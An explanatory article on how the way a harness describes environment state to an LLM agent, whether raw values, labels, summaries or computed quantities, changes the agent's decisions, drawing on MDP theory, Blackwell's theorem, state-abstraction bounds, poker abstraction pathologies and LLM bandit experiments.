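# How the description of world state given to an LLM agent changes its decisions

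## How world state reaches an LLM agent

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to choose actions one after another in an environment such as a code repository, a hospital record system or a video game. The model has no direct contact with that environment. A surrounding program, called the harness, gathers information about the environment, writes it into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, carries out the action the model names, then repeats the process. Whoever writes the harness therefore decides which facts about the environment reach the model, and in what words.

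### The decision loop

The standard mathematical description of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. A state is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what happens next. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking a in s. At each step the agent reads the state and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and yields a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A good policy earns a high total reward over the long run, which sometimes means giving up reward now.

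In an MDP, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Because of this Markov property, an agent that receives the full state needs no memory.

Few agents receive the full state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only an observation, which may fit several states equally well. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where one corridor junction can look like another. If the robot reacts only to its latest observation, it has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same. This causes the most trouble when two states look identical to the agent but call for different actions, which is called aliasing. A smaller example in the same paper has four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. The other three squares look alike, but the agent should move east from the second and west from the fourth.

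The robot can use its memory of past moves and observations to estimate where it is. Suppose it is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares, and each move works 90% of the time and otherwise goes the wrong way. If it moves east twice without finding the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square is about 74%. A belief state is a set of such probabilities, one for each possible state. Once the agent has computed it correctly, nothing else in the history would help it choose an action. The classical design therefore has two parts. An estimator turns observations and past actions into a belief state, and a policy turns the belief state into an action.

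Recent papers describe LLM agents in the same terms. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), for instance, treats the agent as a POMDP in which the model chooses among the available actions based on the current observation and the interaction history. LLM agents differ from the robot in two ways. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, so reward is usually used to score the finished episode, not to train the agent along the way. There is also usually no separate estimator with exact probabilities, so the model has to infer the state of the world from text.

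### A prompt rebuilt at every step

That text has to be sent with every call, because an LLM retains nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. (A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, which saves resending it, but the model still works from that conversation.) *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) points out that an agent makes a sequence of decisions through independent calls, so the prompt must contain whatever the model needs to know about the present state and the past.

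*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot harness that rebuilds the prompt for each model call. The whole loop, printed in about twenty lines of code, assembles the prompt, calls the model, executes one action, appends the result and repeats. The assembly function sorts material by how long it stays valid. Operating rules and a description of the robot's body stay in place throughout a task. Camera images and a symbolic map of the scene expire quickly, so the harness replaces them before every decision. The record of instructions, replies and action results grows as the task proceeds.

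Leaving such details aside, the prompt at step t has the form

prompt_t = I + φ(o_t, h_t) + A_t

where I stands for the fixed instructions, o_t for the current observation, h_t for the record of earlier observations and actions, and A_t for the list of available actions. The plus signs mean only that the harness joins pieces of text. The rule φ (the Greek letter phi) turns observation and history into the description that the model reads. Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule of this kind a state abstraction, because it typically maps many different states or histories to one description.

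Pasting in the complete transcript is one possible φ, and a common one. It is not quite a raw record, though. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) defines the agent's observations as environment responses that the harness has already formatted, and the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) likewise puts a perception function, which may be a text wrapper, between the environment's state and anything the agent receives. (Readers who go to these papers should know that many of them use "state" for the text in the prompt. Here the word always refers to the environment.)

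*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) changes φ while holding the model and the task constant. Its φ is a short Python program that writes a new description from its own previous output, the latest observation and the last action. The task instruction appears elsewhere in the prompt. In one household task, the agent must find an object and put it somewhere. The program for that task keeps the agent's location, the places it has already searched, the target's location, what the agent is holding and the phase of the task. When an observation lists the objects on a shelf, the program marks the shelf as searched, checks whether the wanted object is there, and discards the observation's text. Later prompts omit the other objects, so the agent would have to go back and look again if one of them turned out to matter.

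*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested eight descriptions of the same game, in which LLM agents repeatedly chose routes through a congested road network. The descriptions combined three choices: whether an agent received everyone's past moves or only its own, its payoffs or its regrets (how much higher its payoff would have been on the best route), and the full chat or a summary. The description affected how closely play approached the game's theoretical equilibrium and how steady it was from round to round.

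The harness also affects what an agent takes to be true. In *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, Yi and Song (2026) kept the coding task, environment, model and random seed the same, varied the harness, and asked the model to report its view of the task and forecast how it would develop. For example, one harness might run a risky command and show the resulting error, while another blocks the command and reports only the block. The model's reports differed substantially between harnesses, often when the final success or failure did not reveal the difference. Because these were forecasts over imagined steps, they are evidence of the model's stated beliefs more than of its behavior in live runs, although larger differences in the reports accompanied larger differences in later actions.

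In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness, together with its interaction with the model, accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes. This figure includes more than the effect of φ, because the harnesses also differed in tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules, and much of the gap came from how often an agent produced any answer at all. Still, the result shows that a benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness.

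### One real prompt: King of the Hill

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete example, with the full prompt and every threshold behind it. The researchers, from Electronic Arts and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, built a shooting game in which two teams of two fight over a goal zone. A team wins by holding the zone for eight seconds in total, and loses half its progress whenever one of its members dies. About twice a second, an LLM (Google's Gemma 3 27B) assigns each of its two agents one of four skills: Navigate, Combat, Secure or Retreat. Small neural networks, trained separately by reinforcement learning, then do the running and shooting.

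The fixed instructions contain the rules, guidance on when to use each skill, advice on teamwork and a requirement to reply with only two numbers. The changing part describes the current state of the game. To produce this description, the harness discretises continuous quantities, dividing them into ranges at fixed thresholds and printing a label for each range. Distances run from 0 to 1.

| Field | What the harness prints | Number beside the label? |
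|---|---|---|
| Health of each agent | HIGH above 66%, MEDIUM above 33%, otherwise LOW | Yes |
| Distance to goal zone | NEAR below 0.15, MID below 0.30, otherwise FAR | Yes |
| Distance to enemy, to health pickup, and between teammates | Same thresholds as above | No |
| Time remaining | PLENTY above 66%, LIMITED above 33%, otherwise URGENT | Yes |
| In goal zone; enemy visible; pickup available | YES or NO | No number involved |
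| Current skill | Name of the skill | No number involved |
| Goal progress | Percentage | No label |

In the paper's sample prompt, one agent has health HIGH (100 %) and the other MEDIUM (53 %). Both are NEAR the goal, at 0.00 and 0.01, but a separate YES or NO field shows the model that only the first is inside the zone. The paper's main text describes the labels as a replacement for continuous values, intended to help the model reason about tactics. In the sample, however, three kinds of label accompany the number instead of replacing it.

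Other parts of the state never reach the model. The trained networks receive 20 numbers, including the angles to enemies, ally and goal and seven distance readings to whatever lies ahead, but the LLM's prompt contains none of these angles or readings. Each team has its own progress towards eight seconds, but the prompt gives only one team's. The description includes no history beyond each agent's current skill and the running totals, so when an enemy steps behind a wall, the prompt shows only NO and not where the enemy was. The prompt also omits the thresholds. The instructions allow Retreat only at "critical" health, but no field uses that word, so the model has to match it to LOW or to some percentage.

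The paper does not show whether the labels helped. The LLM-led team won 46.4% of 1,000 episodes against a hand-written rule system that won 51.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and it clearly beat a single network trained on the whole game. But Hösch and colleagues ran no ablation of the labels (a rerun with one component removed or changed), and they list the untested, manually designed prompt among their limitations. The LLM mostly chose Retreat at low health, but its instructions called for that, so a prompt with bare percentages might have produced the same pattern.

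Madureira and Schlangen (2020) found in *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* that designers of early dialogue systems picked state variables from experience, and that papers in the field often did little to justify their choice of state description or did not clearly define it.

### Four operations on a description

Labelling can mean any of four different things a harness does to a state before putting it in the prompt, and people often fail to distinguish them when arguing about descriptions.

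A description of world state can leave a variable out, as the King of the Hill harness does with the angle to an enemy. It can merge values, so that enemy distances of 0.01 and 0.14 both become NEAR. It can rename values one for one. For example, 4.8 of the required 8 seconds is equivalent to 60% progress, and "band 3" is equivalent to HIGH if both cover exactly the same range. It can also add a quantity computed from others, such as a regret printed next to a payoff.

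Only leaving out and merging lose information. They do so when two different states produce the same text, because the agent cannot tell the states apart from that text. Even then the loss may be harmless, because the agent may infer the missing value from other fields, or the merged states may call for the same action (reinforcement learning theory gives exact conditions for this). Renaming keeps every distinction if the agent knows what the new names mean. Adding removes nothing and can supply facts the agent lacked, such as the regret, which a driver cannot calculate from their own route's payoff alone.

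Renaming and adding can still change decisions because they affect legibility, which is how easily the agent can extract what its decision needs from a description. A new name can also produce a framing effect, in which wording changes a decision even though the facts stay the same. For example, people respond differently to the same outcome when it is worded as a gain rather than a loss. Peleg Pelc and colleagues make a related distinction between context engineering, which concerns what information the model receives and where it appears in the prompt, and prompt engineering, which concerns the exact words.

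A label can involve different operations depending on how it is used. HIGH (100 %) adds a computed label to a value that remains in view, so the agent loses no information. Replacing the enemy's distance with NEAR merges a range of values and also gives that range a name with a meaning of its own. If an agent acts differently when an experiment replaces raw numbers with bare labels, the cause may be the lost distinctions, the words used as labels, or both. The effect of a summary, a shorter text that replaces the record of past observations and actions, is even harder to interpret because a summary may combine all four operations.

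### Four positions

People who build and study these agents disagree about which φ a designer should choose. Some would show the agent the raw state, with values as the environment records them, because later reasoning cannot reliably recover a distinction that the description left out. Others would summarise the state and compute useful quantities in advance, because a model can overlook what matters in a long or purely numerical record. A more sceptical group considers every description a framing, including raw numbers, because names, units and order may change a decision even when the facts stay the same. Others would fit the description to the agent, because they think the best φ depends on the model and task and that designers can identify it only by measuring performance.

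## The case for showing the raw state

The main argument for showing the raw state is that designers can't reliably foresee which values an agent will need. A designer writes φ before the agent has met the situations it will have to handle, so dropping or merging a value means assuming that no decision will depend on it. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may have no way to find out. Designers who favor raw state prefer to pass the values on and let the agent work out which of them matter.

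### More information never hurts an ideal agent

The principle behind this view dates to *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), which compares ways of gathering evidence before a decision. In Blackwell's sense, an "experiment" is any procedure whose outcome depends on the unknown true state, so a line in a prompt that reports an agent's health counts as one. Experiment α is more informative than experiment β if, in every decision problem, someone who sees the outcome of α can match any result achievable with β.

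Blackwell related this to a second condition, called sufficiency. α is sufficient for β if a person who has only the outcome of α can imitate β perfectly, using dice or another random device if necessary. Sufficiency implies that α is more informative, because the person can always imitate β and then do whatever they would have done with the real thing. They may also find a better use for α.

In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. Two other statisticians, Sherman and Stein, extended it to experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the modern version: with the more informative signal, every Bayesian decision maker can expect to do at least as well. (A Bayesian decision maker updates probabilities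 correctly and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff.)

The theorem applies directly to labels. An agent can work out the label MEDIUM from "health 53", but it cannot recover 53 from MEDIUM. Replacing the number with the label can therefore never help an ideal agent and may harm it. Printing both, as the King of the Hill harness does for health, does not make such an agent's decisions worse.

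### Where the thresholds fall

A simplified example shows how large the harm can be. Suppose an agent's health is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If it fights, it wins (+1) with health above 50 and loses (−1) with health below 50. Retreating scores 0. An agent that sees the exact number fights only when its health is above 50 and scores 0.50 on average.

If the harness instead prints only LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, with cuts at 33 and 66, the agent should fight on HIGH and retreat on LOW. MEDIUM covers 17 health values at which the agent would lose and 16 at which it would win, so it should retreat there too. It now earns 0.34, missing the 0.16 it would have earned by fighting with health between 50 and 66.

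The agent should retreat at health 40 and fight at health 60, but both are labeled MEDIUM, a problem called aliasing. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because retreating is the best choice when the agent sees only that label.

The table compares several descriptions. The last column shows what happens if a tougher enemy arrives and the agent needs health above 66 to win.

| What the agent sees | Average score, fights won above 50 | Average score, fights won above 66 |
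|---|---|---|
| Exact health | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Three labels, cut at 33 and 66 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Two labels, cut at 50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Five labels, cut at 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Four labels, cut at 33, 50 and 66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Against the original enemy, two labels do as well as the exact number, while five do worse. Where the boundaries between labels fall matters more than the number of labels. With an odd number of equal-width labels, the middle one always covers values on both sides of 50, and it would take 51 such labels to come within 0.01 of the full score.

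Against the tougher enemy, the two-label scheme drops to 0.18 because its upper label now covers 34 health values at which the agent would win and 16 at which it would lose. The three-label scheme, which was the worst of the five, now does as well as the exact number. Blackwell's theorem does not rank these two schemes, since neither can be computed from the other. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) restates the ordering in terms of the highest expected reward a rational agent can obtain. It treats the ordering as partial, so some pairs of descriptions have no ranking, and which one is better depends on the task.

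The four-label scheme matches the exact number in both columns, but only a designer who knew about both enemies would have chosen it. A designer can show the exact number without knowing about them.

### Which distinctions an agent can do without

Some merging of states is harmless, and reinforcement learning researchers have worked out when. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted earlier proposals into five types according to what merged states must have in common. The definitions rely on action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

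*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) lists the five types from strictest to loosest. An abstraction that meets one condition in the table also meets every condition below it, so the lower rows allow more merging.

| What merged states must share | Is the best plan made from the merged description always optimal? |
|---|---|
| The reward for each action, and the probability of moving into each merged group | Yes |
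| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action under optimal play | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | No |

Abel illustrates harmless merging with a wide hallway whose exit is at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect how soon it can get out, so φ can keep the distance to the exit and drop the other coordinate. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) uses a similar grid with the reward along the top row, where one merged state per row is enough however wide the grid is. In the health example, the cuts at 33 and 66 fail even the loosest condition, but the single cut at 50 meets even the strictest, because each action earns the same reward everywhere within a label.

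An agent may need to tell two states apart even when the best action is the same in both, because it may have to choose which one to head for. This explains the last row of the table. Suppose an agent faces two doors. Opening the left door loses 1 point and leads to a room with a chest worth 10. Opening the right door loses nothing and leads to a room with a chest worth 2. The best action in both rooms is to open the chest, so a rule that looks only at best actions may give both rooms the same name. An agent that plans with this description treats the doors as leading to the same room, so it takes the right door and ends up with 2 points instead of 9. Requiring merged states to share the value of the best action as well would keep the rooms apart.

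*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives an example with four state variables: a color, a counter and two coordinates. To preserve the optimal action values, φ has to keep the color and both coordinates. Both coordinates are enough to preserve the best action and its value, and one coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone. But a standard planning algorithm that receives only that one coordinate produces a suboptimal policy. Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, can fail in the same way. The optimal policy can still be expressed in the merged description, and Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search for policies directly may find it. Similarly, if a harness printed only a recommended action for each state, an agent would do well by following the recommendations but would lack the information it needed to compare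 longer plans.

For a designer, the difficulty with all these conditions is checking them. Deciding whether two states share their optimal action values often means solving the task first, and as Abel and colleagues remark, this defeats the purpose of simplifying it. Abel's thesis adds that finding the abstraction that merges the most states is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Someone who writes thresholds for an LLM agent has usually done neither calculation. (Researchers have begun to let programs search for good abstractions, as Chittepu and colleagues do for LLM agents.)

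### The price of merging similar states

Exact equality is rare outside toy problems, so a practical φ merges states that are only similar. Abel and colleagues worked out how much this can cost. Suppose φ merges two states only if, for every action, their optimal action values differ by at most ε. Then an agent that follows the best policy for the merged problem loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy for the original problem, whichever state it starts from.

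The proof has three steps. First, merging introduces an error of up to ε in the value of an action, and the same error can recur at each later step, discounted by γ each time, for a total of ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Second, the agent may overrate a bad action by this amount and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Third, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

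With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, and the bound on its loss is 200ε. Merging states whose values differ by 0.01 may therefore lose the agent up to 2 of those 10. At ε = 0.05 the bound reaches 10, so it no longer rules out any loss. The guarantee also weakens as the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.95, it no longer rules out any loss at ε = 0.025.

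The guarantee is far weaker for merging states with similar rewards and similar transition probabilities, even though the exact version of this condition is the strictest of the five. Small differences in probability can add up across all the states an agent might reach, so the bound becomes 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of states and ε now limits the differences in reward and probability. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, this is about 180,000ε.

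These are worst-case losses, and actual losses can be much smaller. Abel and colleagues tried the method on five small problems with γ = 0.95. On two, a ten-state chain and a grid with mines, merging removed states with little or no loss in performance. Results on the other problems depended on how much mistakes reduced performance. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical values, so exact merging removed no states. But performance declined gradually as ε grew, because many policies were nearly as good as the best one.

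In Taxi, where the agent has to deliver passengers to their destinations, performance instead held until ε reached roughly 0.02 to 0.025 and then fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the task's goal, because the agent earns no reward at all once the merged description omits something it needs in order to finish. Many tasks for LLM agents are similar, since a software patch that almost passes its tests still fails. Abel and colleagues also solved each problem first and used the true action values to decide what to merge, which harness designers can't do.

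### From hand-cut boxes to pixels

Early reinforcement learning researchers often had to discretise by hand, dividing continuous measurements into ranges. A standard test was to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Michie and Chambers's 1968 program for this task, BOXES, divided the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed into ranges. It treated each combination of ranges as a box and learned which way to push in each one. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used 162 boxes for the same task. They divided the pole's angle at zero and at 1 and 6 degrees on either side, with narrow ranges near upright, and used three ranges for each of the other quantities.

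This worked because the designers understood the physics of a pole well enough to have a fair idea of where a small change in angle would call for a different push, and they put their cutoffs there. In the health example, the equivalent is knowing that the course of a fight changes at 50.

Such knowledge was harder to supply for video games, because every game has different objects and rules. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to play seven Atari games from screen images, and it beat earlier learning methods on six of them. Their 2015 follow-up in *Nature* used the same network design and settings for 49 games, and the program reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Many researchers concluded that a learner with enough data would find better features than a person could design.

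Still, Mnih and colleagues altered the console's images before the network received them, converting them to greyscale and shrinking them to 84 by 84 pixels. They also gave the network the four most recent frames together to deal with aliasing. A single image from *Pong* shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, which can determine whether the paddle should go up or down. So even the best-known success of raw input depended on people deciding what an observation should contain.

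Later work also complicated the lesson. Abel describes a study in which Liang and colleagues hand-designed features for Atari games, including the relative positions of objects and colors. With these features, a simple learning algorithm scored competitively with many deep networks.

The comparison with LLM agents has another limit. Each network in the 2015 results trained on 50 million frames of its game, about 38 days of play, so it had time to learn which pixels mattered. An LLM agent with fixed weights gets no such training during a task. If a harness gives it 20 unlabelled numbers, the agent has to interpret them using the prompt and what it learned beforehand.

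### Agents that are not ideal

Blackwell's decision maker knows how likely each observation is in each state, takes in the whole observation without effort, and computes the best action. A real agent may do all three less well. In the example above, an agent that sees "health 60" needs to know that the likely outcome of a fight changes at 50. If it doesn't, the exact number may be less useful to it than a label designed by someone who did.

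The theorem's proof also assumes that an agent can ignore information it does not need, so that an agent with more information can always act as if it had less. But a person reading a long report, or a model reading a long prompt, must make an effort to ignore irrelevant material and sometimes fails.

Redundant detail can hinder even simple learning programs. Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, studied Goofspiel, a game in which two players with identical hands bid for prize cards revealed one at a time. In one setup, a player was given its own hand and four facts: the current prize, the prizes still to come, the opponent's remaining cards and the difference in points. The opponent was given the full record of play. Neither side has an inherent advantage in this game, yet after ten million training steps the player with the shorter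 description did slightly better. Fujii's explanation is that the four facts were sufficient and that the redundancy in the full record slowed the other player's learning.

In the same experiments, knowing only the opponent's cards, or only the difference in points, was hardly better than knowing none of the four facts, but both could make a considerable difference when combined with the others. A designer who tested each fact separately might well have left these two out.

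### When a finer view makes a worse poker player

Poker offers a more surprising objection, because more detail has led to worse strategies there even when the computer solved the simplified game exactly. Full-size poker has too many situations to solve directly, so researchers long relied on abstraction. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sort the possible private hands into groups, solve the resulting smaller game, and then play every hand in a group the same way in the full game. A poor grouping makes the resulting strategy easier to beat, and researchers naturally expected finer groups to always help.

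Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this on Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to solve completely. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card and bets, then a shared card appears and they bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The researchers computed an equilibrium for each abstracted game, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. They then measured how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the full game, which is how much more than the game's normal value a perfect opponent could win against it. The figures are in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

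| First player's view of the cards | Opponent's view in the solved game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Jacks and queens merged | Jacks and queens merged | 272.2 |
| Jacks and queens merged | All ranks separate | 274.1 |
| All ranks separate | All ranks separate | 359.9 |
| Full view | All ranks separate | 491.0 |
| All ranks merged | Full view | 219.3 |
| Jacks and queens merged | Full view | 69.0 |
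| All ranks separate | Full view | 55.2 |
| Full view | Full view | 0.0 |

(Except in the full view, a player learns only whether the shared card matches their own, and not what it is.)

Letting both players tell jacks from queens made the first player's strategy about a third more exploitable. A player with a full view of the game was also more exploitable, at 491.0, than a player who could not see the rank of their own card before the shared card appeared, at 219.3. This happened because the fully informed player's strategy came from a game against an opponent with a restricted view, while the other player's strategy came from a game against an opponent who could see everything.

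Waugh and colleagues also computed the least exploitable equilibrium for each abstraction, because a game can have several equilibria and the solver might have returned a more exploitable one. When the opponent's ranks were separate, separating the first player's ranks still raised exploitability, from 273.8 to 357.7.

The paper explains the effect with a small game in which a player chooses between actions A and B. If the opponent replies with c, A yields 8 and B yields 5. If the opponent replies with d, A yields 0 and B yields 6. The opponent has two other replies, but B always yields at least 5. Suppose the simplified game includes only reply c. A player who has only B gets 5, and B is a decent choice in the full game too. If the designer adds A, the player switches to it because it yields 8. In the full game, the opponent replies with d and the player gets 0. The extra option led the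 player to exploit a weakness that the real opponent does not have.

Giving the opponent more options in the simplified game can also leave the player with a worse strategy. If the opponent has only the other two replies, a and b, the player's equilibrium strategies include the one that is best in the full game. Adding c shifts the player to a different mixture of A and B, which does badly against d. The worst-case payoff falls to about 3.3, compared with the 5.3 or so that the best strategy in the full game guarantees.

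These results are consistent with Blackwell's, which assumes a world that does not change with the decision maker's view of it. Waugh and colleagues prove that a finer view left the poker player with every strategy they had before. The solver picked a worse strategy because it evaluated strategies against the wrong opponent. Waugh and colleagues also prove that when the solver's opponent has a full view, refining the player's own view never makes the result more exploitable, and the last four rows of the table follow this pattern. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) contains a similar proof for a newer mathematical model of such games.

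The danger for an LLM agent would come from mistaken assumptions about its surroundings. For example, if a designer develops an agent against one scripted opponent, extra detail could help the agent exploit habits that other opponents do not share. An agent repairing code alone has no opponent to misjudge, so the poker result is only weak evidence against showing it the raw state.

It is also unclear how often the effect matters in practice. Waugh and colleagues acknowledged that the program that solved the largest abstracted game had generally won the annual computer poker competition. Waugh, Morrill and colleagues (2015) report in *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* that the problem does not seem to occur to any significant degree in large poker games. They object to fixed abstractions because a designer has to foresee what the learner will face, which is closer to the general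 case for raw state. Even an abstraction that fits ideal play perfectly can fail, because it may omit situations that ideal players never reach but that matter for punishing an opponent's mistakes. Their method instead learns which situations to treat alike as it works out the strategy.

Poker programs have since moved further away from solving a single abstracted game in advance. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes DeepStack, the first program to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em. DeepStack computes its strategy during play by searching ahead from the current situation, and uses neural networks to estimate the value of positions it doesn't have time to search. It still abstracts the possible actions during this search.

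## The case for summaries and computed quantities

The opposing argument is that an agent can use only what it can read. Unlike Blackwell's ideal decision maker, an LLM may overlook a fact in its prompt, misread it, or make a mistake when using it. An overlooked fact is as useless to the agent as one the harness left out, and a misread fact can be worse, because the agent has no reason to look for it again.

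Designers who favor summaries and computed quantities do some of the agent's reading and calculating in advance. The harness might condense a long transcript, print the average reward for each action, or show how much more a better choice would have earned. When this information can be derived from data already in the prompt, an ideal agent gains nothing from it. If a real model makes better decisions with it, the model probably had the facts already but was using them badly.

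The relevant line may be hard to find in a long record, or the decision may depend on a sum that the model has to compute because the harness doesn't provide it. Sometimes the model finds the right numbers but misinterprets what they refer to.

### Averages for a slot-machine player

Researchers have used the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, to study how LLM agents handle long records and arithmetic. An agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, which the agent does not know, and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only the result of the button it pressed. Pressing the button with the best record so far is called exploitation. Trying the others, called exploration, may reduce the immediate reward but can reveal a better button.

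When each button in a game gives a reward with a fixed probability, the order of past results carries no information about the buttons. An ideal agent can therefore learn as much about them from a table of how often it has pressed each button and the average reward as from the full list of rounds. If a model plays differently with the table than with the list, the difference must come from how it handles the text.

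Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, ran this comparison on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The main version lasted 100 rounds, and one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time while the other four did so 40% of the time. Besides switching between the raw list and the table, they varied whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether it asked for step-by-step reasoning, whether the model named one button or gave probabilities, and whether the scenario involved buttons or advertisements.

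Total reward over 100 rounds depends heavily on luck, so they also counted the runs in which the agent never pressed the best button in the second half. An agent that has stopped pressing a button cannot discover that it was the best. Here are some GPT-4 results, with ten runs per prompt, beside those of two ordinary algorithms. Thompson sampling picks each button with the probability that it is the best given the results so far, and the greedy algorithm always picks the button with the highest average reward.

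| Prompt or algorithm | Runs that never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds | Rounds spent on the button with the highest average so far |
|---|---|---|
| Raw list only | 50% | 52% |
| Raw list and hint | 70% | 59% |
| Raw list and reasoning | 50% | 78% |
| Averages only | 60% | 99% |
| Averages, hint and reasoning | 30% | 93% |
| Same, with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
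| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% |

Only the prompt with the second reminder led to adequate exploration. With two other prompts, GPT-4 didn't abandon the best button, but it pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the best one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

The averages did not help by themselves. With the table alone, GPT-4 pressed the button with the highest average in 99% of rounds and behaved almost exactly like the greedy algorithm. A computed quantity can make one consideration so easy to use that the agent neglects another. Here the table made it easy to see which button looked best, and GPT-4 neglected how little it knew about the buttons it had rarely pressed.

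To isolate the effect of the table, the researchers kept the hint and the reinforced reasoning and ran 40 games of 200 rounds with each form of history. The agent abandoned the best button in 12% of games with the raw list and 3% with the table of averages. This is a difference of about five games to one, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five. The median reward was higher with the raw list because the agent with averages spent more rounds exploring. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that abandoning the best button matters more over a long game. A 500-round run supports this, since GPT-4 with the basic prompt abandoned the best button in more than 60% of games and earned much less than the standard algorithms. Still, the direct evidence for the table is weak, and it comes from models released in 2023.

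### Separating reading from exploring

An agent that plays a bandit badly may have misread its record, or may have read it correctly and explored too little. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) separates these two causes. In the simplest puzzle, the model receives a finished record for five buttons and must name the one with the highest average. There is nothing to explore, so a wrong answer means the model misread the record or got the arithmetic wrong.

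GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do worse as the record grew longer and as the top two averages drew closer together. A longer record would give an ideal agent better evidence, but it also gave these models more numbers to process. Harris and Slivkins consider this a partial explanation for the earlier failures with raw lists. GPT-5-mini, which they added in a revised version of the paper, named the right button in every puzzle at every length they tried, so it does not need a harness to compute averages for it in this task.

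The length of the record is also limited by the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Goodyear and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) showing that models struggle to extract relevant information as a prompt approaches that limit. If the record exceeds the limit, the harness has to shorten it. Some of the puzzles in Harris and Slivkins had 4,000 rounds, which was too much for every model they could use.

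Those longer puzzles were contextual bandits, where the best button depends on some numbers that appear on a screen and change each round. One average per button is no longer enough, because a button may pay well for some screens and badly for others. The researchers tried three ways to shorten the history:

- keep only the past rounds whose screen numbers were closest to the present ones;
- sort the past rounds into clusters of similar screens, and report the average reward of each button in each cluster;
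- form the clusters, then report only those closest to the present screen.

The first omits rounds, the second merges them, and the third does both. The prompt presented the result as though it were the whole history.

With two screen numbers, two buttons and 4,000 rounds, GPT-4 chose correctly in about 80% to 90% of cases with any of the three methods (somewhat less often when it reasoned step by step). With five screen numbers, five buttons and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o did little better than random guessing with clusters alone, but it was right about 50% of the time with the nearest rounds and about 60% with the nearest clusters. The likely reason is aliasing, since with five numbers a single cluster can cover screens that call for different buttons. Writing a summary involves the same difficulty as setting thresholds for labels.

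In all these numerical puzzles, linear regression did better than the LLMs that were given summaries. This elementary statistical method fits a straight-line relationship between the numbers on the screen and the rewards, and the rewards in these puzzles did follow straight lines. But when Harris and Slivkins used objects in a room instead of numbers and made the relationship non-linear, linear regression still found the best action 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did significantly worse with or without a summary. A harness could run the regression and print its answer, but then the task would hardly need an LLM.

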